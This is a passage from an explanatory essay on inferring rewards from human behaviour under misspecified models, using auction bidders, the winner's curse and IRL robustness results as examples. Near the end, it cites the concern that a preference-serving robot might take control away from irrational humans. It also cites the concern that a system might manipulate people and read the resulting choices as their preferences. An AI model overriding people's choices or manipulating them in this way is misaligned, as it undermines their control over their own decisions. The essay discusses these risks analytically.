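| Maximum causal entropy, in which people also value randomness | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

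A cursed bidder who makes small errors does not meet the Boltzmann condition, because his most common bid is x but his best reply to five other cursed bidders is x − 9.6. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the analyst may get even the best bid wrong.

In auctions and markets, a wrong β can lead to wrong predictions because the analyst usually knows the scale of the reward, since prices are in dollars. Otherwise, a wrong β would only rescale the reward. Suppose someone buys an object for $10 in 73 percent of cases. The object must be worth $11 to him if β = 1 and $20 if β = 0.1. Both estimates correctly imply that he would rather buy than not at $10. But if the price rises to $15, the model with β = 1 predicts that he will buy 2 percent of the time, and the model with β = 0.1 predicts 62 percent.

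*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more favourable result. If a person's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward close to his true one, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the person does. The false bonus doesn't meet this condition, because it has to be 4 to fit the bids with three bidders and 8 with six.

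In later work, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of behaviours, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. Zero means the same ranking and 1 means the exact opposite. They say that a model is ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. They prove two main results:

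- **Small changes in behaviour.** Under any continuous model of choice, including Boltzmann rationality, nearly identical behaviour can come from nearly opposite rewards. For example, with β = 1, a person who gains 0.01 more from one option than another chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time.
- **Wrong beliefs about the world.** Suppose the analyst is slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future, or about which outcomes he thinks will follow from his actions. Then no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake.

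Cursedness belongs to the second case, because a cursed bidder misjudges what will happen if he wins. The used-car example shows how a small mistake can become a large one by this measure. Every car on offer is a lemon, worth nothing, but a buyer with cursedness χ thinks the cars are worth 1,500χ dollars on average. With χ = 0.01, he buys at any price below $15. An analyst who assumes the buyer knows he will get a lemon concludes that a lemon is worth $15 to him. At a price of $10, the analyst therefore thinks the buyer is better off buying, when he is actually better off not buying.

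### A more hopeful measure

The analyst's mistake about the car is small in dollars and shrinks in proportion to χ. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses a measure of error closer to this one, the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

For any finite set of observed actions on a continuous scale, Hong and colleagues can also construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed model's, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to favour exactly the actions in the data.

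Their positive result bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters. If both the real and the assumed choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in those parameters, with constant c, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Roughly, the condition means that if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

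The condition can be checked for a logit bidder whose pleasure in winning, w, is unknown. The log probability of a bid is concave in w, with curvature equal to λ² times the variance of the chance of winning across the bids he might make. The constant c therefore shrinks quickly as the bidder becomes noisier, and for a group like the Ohio students, whose estimated λ is 0, the bound doesn't limit the error at all. The bound is also loose when the model is badly wrong. A precise cursed bidder almost never makes the bids that equilibrium predicts, so the divergence is very large.

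Hong and colleagues also tested their result with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated the program as the true model of their play. As they blended more of it into the assumed model, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily. The experiment is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and blending moves the assumed model towards the truth by construction. An economist who replaces equilibrium with level-k thinking doesn't know whether the new model is closer to the truth than the old one.

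Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best. They also object that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank behaviours in opposite ways. The car example supports both sides. A machine that buys one lemon for $10 on this person's behalf does little harm, but one that buys thousands does a great deal, and each purchase is right according to the inferred reward.

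Mistakes don't always make inference harder. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found in simulations that irrationality sometimes helped reward inference and sometimes hindered it, but that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In the second-price auctions, an analyst who knows that bidders are fully cursed can recover their signals as accurately as those of equilibrium bidders.

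### Learning the mistakes from data

If assuming the wrong bias leads to such large errors, an analyst might prefer to learn the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid of squares, some of which carried rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged their chances of slipping onto the wrong square. The researchers trained a neural network to represent the planner and used it to infer rewards.

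Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the method needed extra assumptions. Every version assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also learned from tasks in which the rewards were known, much as an experimenter knows the payments in an auction. Another had no tasks with known rewards and started from a planner trained to act optimally.

They scored each method by how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward. Averaged over all the simulated people, the version with known rewards scored 89.5 percent, the version that started from optimal planning 86.4 percent, assuming Boltzmann rationality 79.7 percent, and assuming optimality 67.0 percent. The next table gives the results for simulated people who made no mistakes, along with how often each method correctly predicted their moves after the walls in the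 grid changed.

| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, started from optimal planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

An analyst who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have recovered almost nothing about the rewards, while the method with the worst predictions recovered them almost perfectly. Predicting the exact move is partly luck, though, because several moves are often equally good in these grids. The exact formula is not a safe choice either, because its score fell to 8.7 percent when the simulated people chose with Boltzmann errors.

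People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human mistakes assumed a person's behaviour stays fixed. In the Avery–Kagel auctions, experienced bidders were much less cursed than inexperienced ones. Anyone who estimated the bias from beginners and applied it to experienced bidders would overcorrect.

### Language models as bidders

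The same question arises about what language models' bids show. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in first-price auctions of the Kagel–Levin type. The average winner's loss was 2.54 with four bidders, 4.40 with five, 5.46 with six and 5.55 with seven.

The language model's losses grow with group size, as in the human winner's curse, but this doesn't show that it neglected what winning reveals. If equilibrium bidders got a fixed pleasure w from winning, the winner's average profit would be a/(N+1) − w, which also falls as N grows. Between four and seven bidders it would fall by 0.075a, compared with about 0.18a under full cursedness. The observed fall of about 3 would fit an interval width a of roughly 40 if bidders enjoy winning and 17 if they are fully cursed, so an analyst has to compare the losses with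 the actual width before drawing a conclusion. A language model also receives nothing equivalent to the cash paid in a human experiment. The instructions can tell it to maximise profit, but whether it pursues that goal is part of what the analyst wants to know.

Khaleti and Tavakoli (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, avoided some of this ambiguity by giving six small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, so wrong beliefs about rivals could not explain the models' losses. They built the bidding problems from eBay prices and a simulated advertising market, and compared the models' bids with those of an exact calculator. On the eBay problems, when the models had to reason for 768 tokens (short pieces of text) and winners paid their own bids, wrong answers lost 7 to 17 percent of the surplus that the calculator earned. When the models had up to 4,096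 tokens and could stop earlier, five of the six recovered at least 91 percent of the calculator's advantage over a model that did no reasoning. The auctions had no common value, so the experiment does not test the winner's curse.

### What would help

Varying the number of bidders can help an analyst separate cursedness (χ) from pleasure in winning (w). With six bidders, bids of x imply w = 8(1−χ), so the bidder could be fully cursed with no pleasure in winning, unbiased with a pleasure of 8, or anything in between. With three bidders, the same bids imply w = 4(1−χ). Only χ = 1 and w = 0 satisfy both equations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that rewards learned in sufficiently different environments transfer to new ones even if the analyst can't pin them down completely. But this method works only if the analyst's model includes the right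 explanation. If the analyst had allowed for pleasure in winning but not cursedness, he could have learned from the two group sizes that his model was wrong, but not why.

Avery and Kagel gave one of two bidders a real bonus of 1 for winning, and both bidders knew about it. In equilibrium, this small bonus is enough for the favoured bidder to win every auction. The other bidder realises that he wins only when the object is worth little, so he bids less, and this lets the favoured bidder bid still more. According to *Cursed Rationalizability*, the favoured bidder actually won 62 to 71 percent of auctions. If both bidders were fully cursed, he would win about 78 percent. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would struggle to detect this real bonus, although in the Kagel–Levin auction the same assumption led him to infer a bonus that didn't exist.

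Calibration only helps if people make the same mistakes in the new setting, and they may not. The value of χ was unstable between rounds, and Hendricks and colleagues rejected full cursedness for large firms in the oil-lease study. A correction estimated from students could make estimates for oil companies worse.

An analyst can distinguish a fully cursed bidder from an unbiased one who enjoys winning by asking what he thinks the object will be worth if he wins. With six bidders and a = 24, a fully cursed bidder with signal x would answer x, while an unbiased bidder who enjoys winning would answer about x − 8.6. Asking about rivals' bids would not help, because a fully cursed bidder correctly predicts how often his rivals make each bid. However, asking about the object's worth may lead people to think about something they would otherwise have overlooked. Without such questions, an analyst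 can describe past behaviour correctly and still mispredict future behaviour, because, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues, behaviour leaves open how an agent thinks the world works, and therefore what it will do when conditions change.

An analyst can report every reward that fits the observed choices instead of picking one. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* does this for quantal response equilibrium, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) seeks a set of feasible rewards without assuming that the person acts optimally. Grundl similarly gives a range of values for private-value bids. In the six-bidder example, this approach gives a range for w of 0 to 8. A seller deciding whether to announce the object's value then learns that the price could fall by 5.14 or rise by 2.86, so he should test the announcement on a few auctions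 first. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it would have stopped him from acting on the false bonus. It can still mislead if none of the explanations considered is right.

### The bid or the value behind it

Suppose a program bids on behalf of one of six fully cursed bidders, who has a signal of 100 and would bid 100 himself. If he cares only about money, that bid loses 5.14 each time it wins, or about 0.86 per auction. His best bid is then 90.4, which rarely wins and roughly breaks even. If winning also gives him pleasure worth 8, his best bid is 100, which gains him about 0.48 per auction. He would lose that gain if the program bid 90.4. If the program assigns probability p to the pleasure being real, the bid that maximises his expected gain is 100 − 9.6(1 − p), or 95.2 when the chance is even. The program should lower the bid at least a little unless it is certain that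 the pleasure is real. It cannot learn p from his bids, because they fit both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann saw a danger in correcting people's choices. They argue that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They define overriding someone's preferences as putting him in a situation where his own behaviour serves his reward function badly. But they concede that the definition has no natural starting point, and failing to make a person fully rational also counts as overriding him. By that standard, the program overrides the cursed bidder if it leaves his bid at 100.

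A program that treats bids as preferences can also mistake the effects of manipulation for what people want. An auction site could make winning more exciting, or hide information that would make bidders more cautious, and its customers would bid more. The program would record the higher bids as stronger preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products.

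The program could instead tell the bidder that people who bid their signals in auctions like this one pay about 5 too much on average when they win, and ask whether he still wants to bid 100. If he lowers his bid, he probably never got pleasure from winning. If he keeps it, he may enjoy winning, but he may also not have absorbed the information, since Charness and Levin's participants kept overbidding through 30 rounds of feedback. Koch and Penczynski's bidders did better when the rules spelled out what winning would mean, so the program should state the expected loss at his own bid. He can then decide whether winning is worth that much to him, which the program could not infer from his bids.
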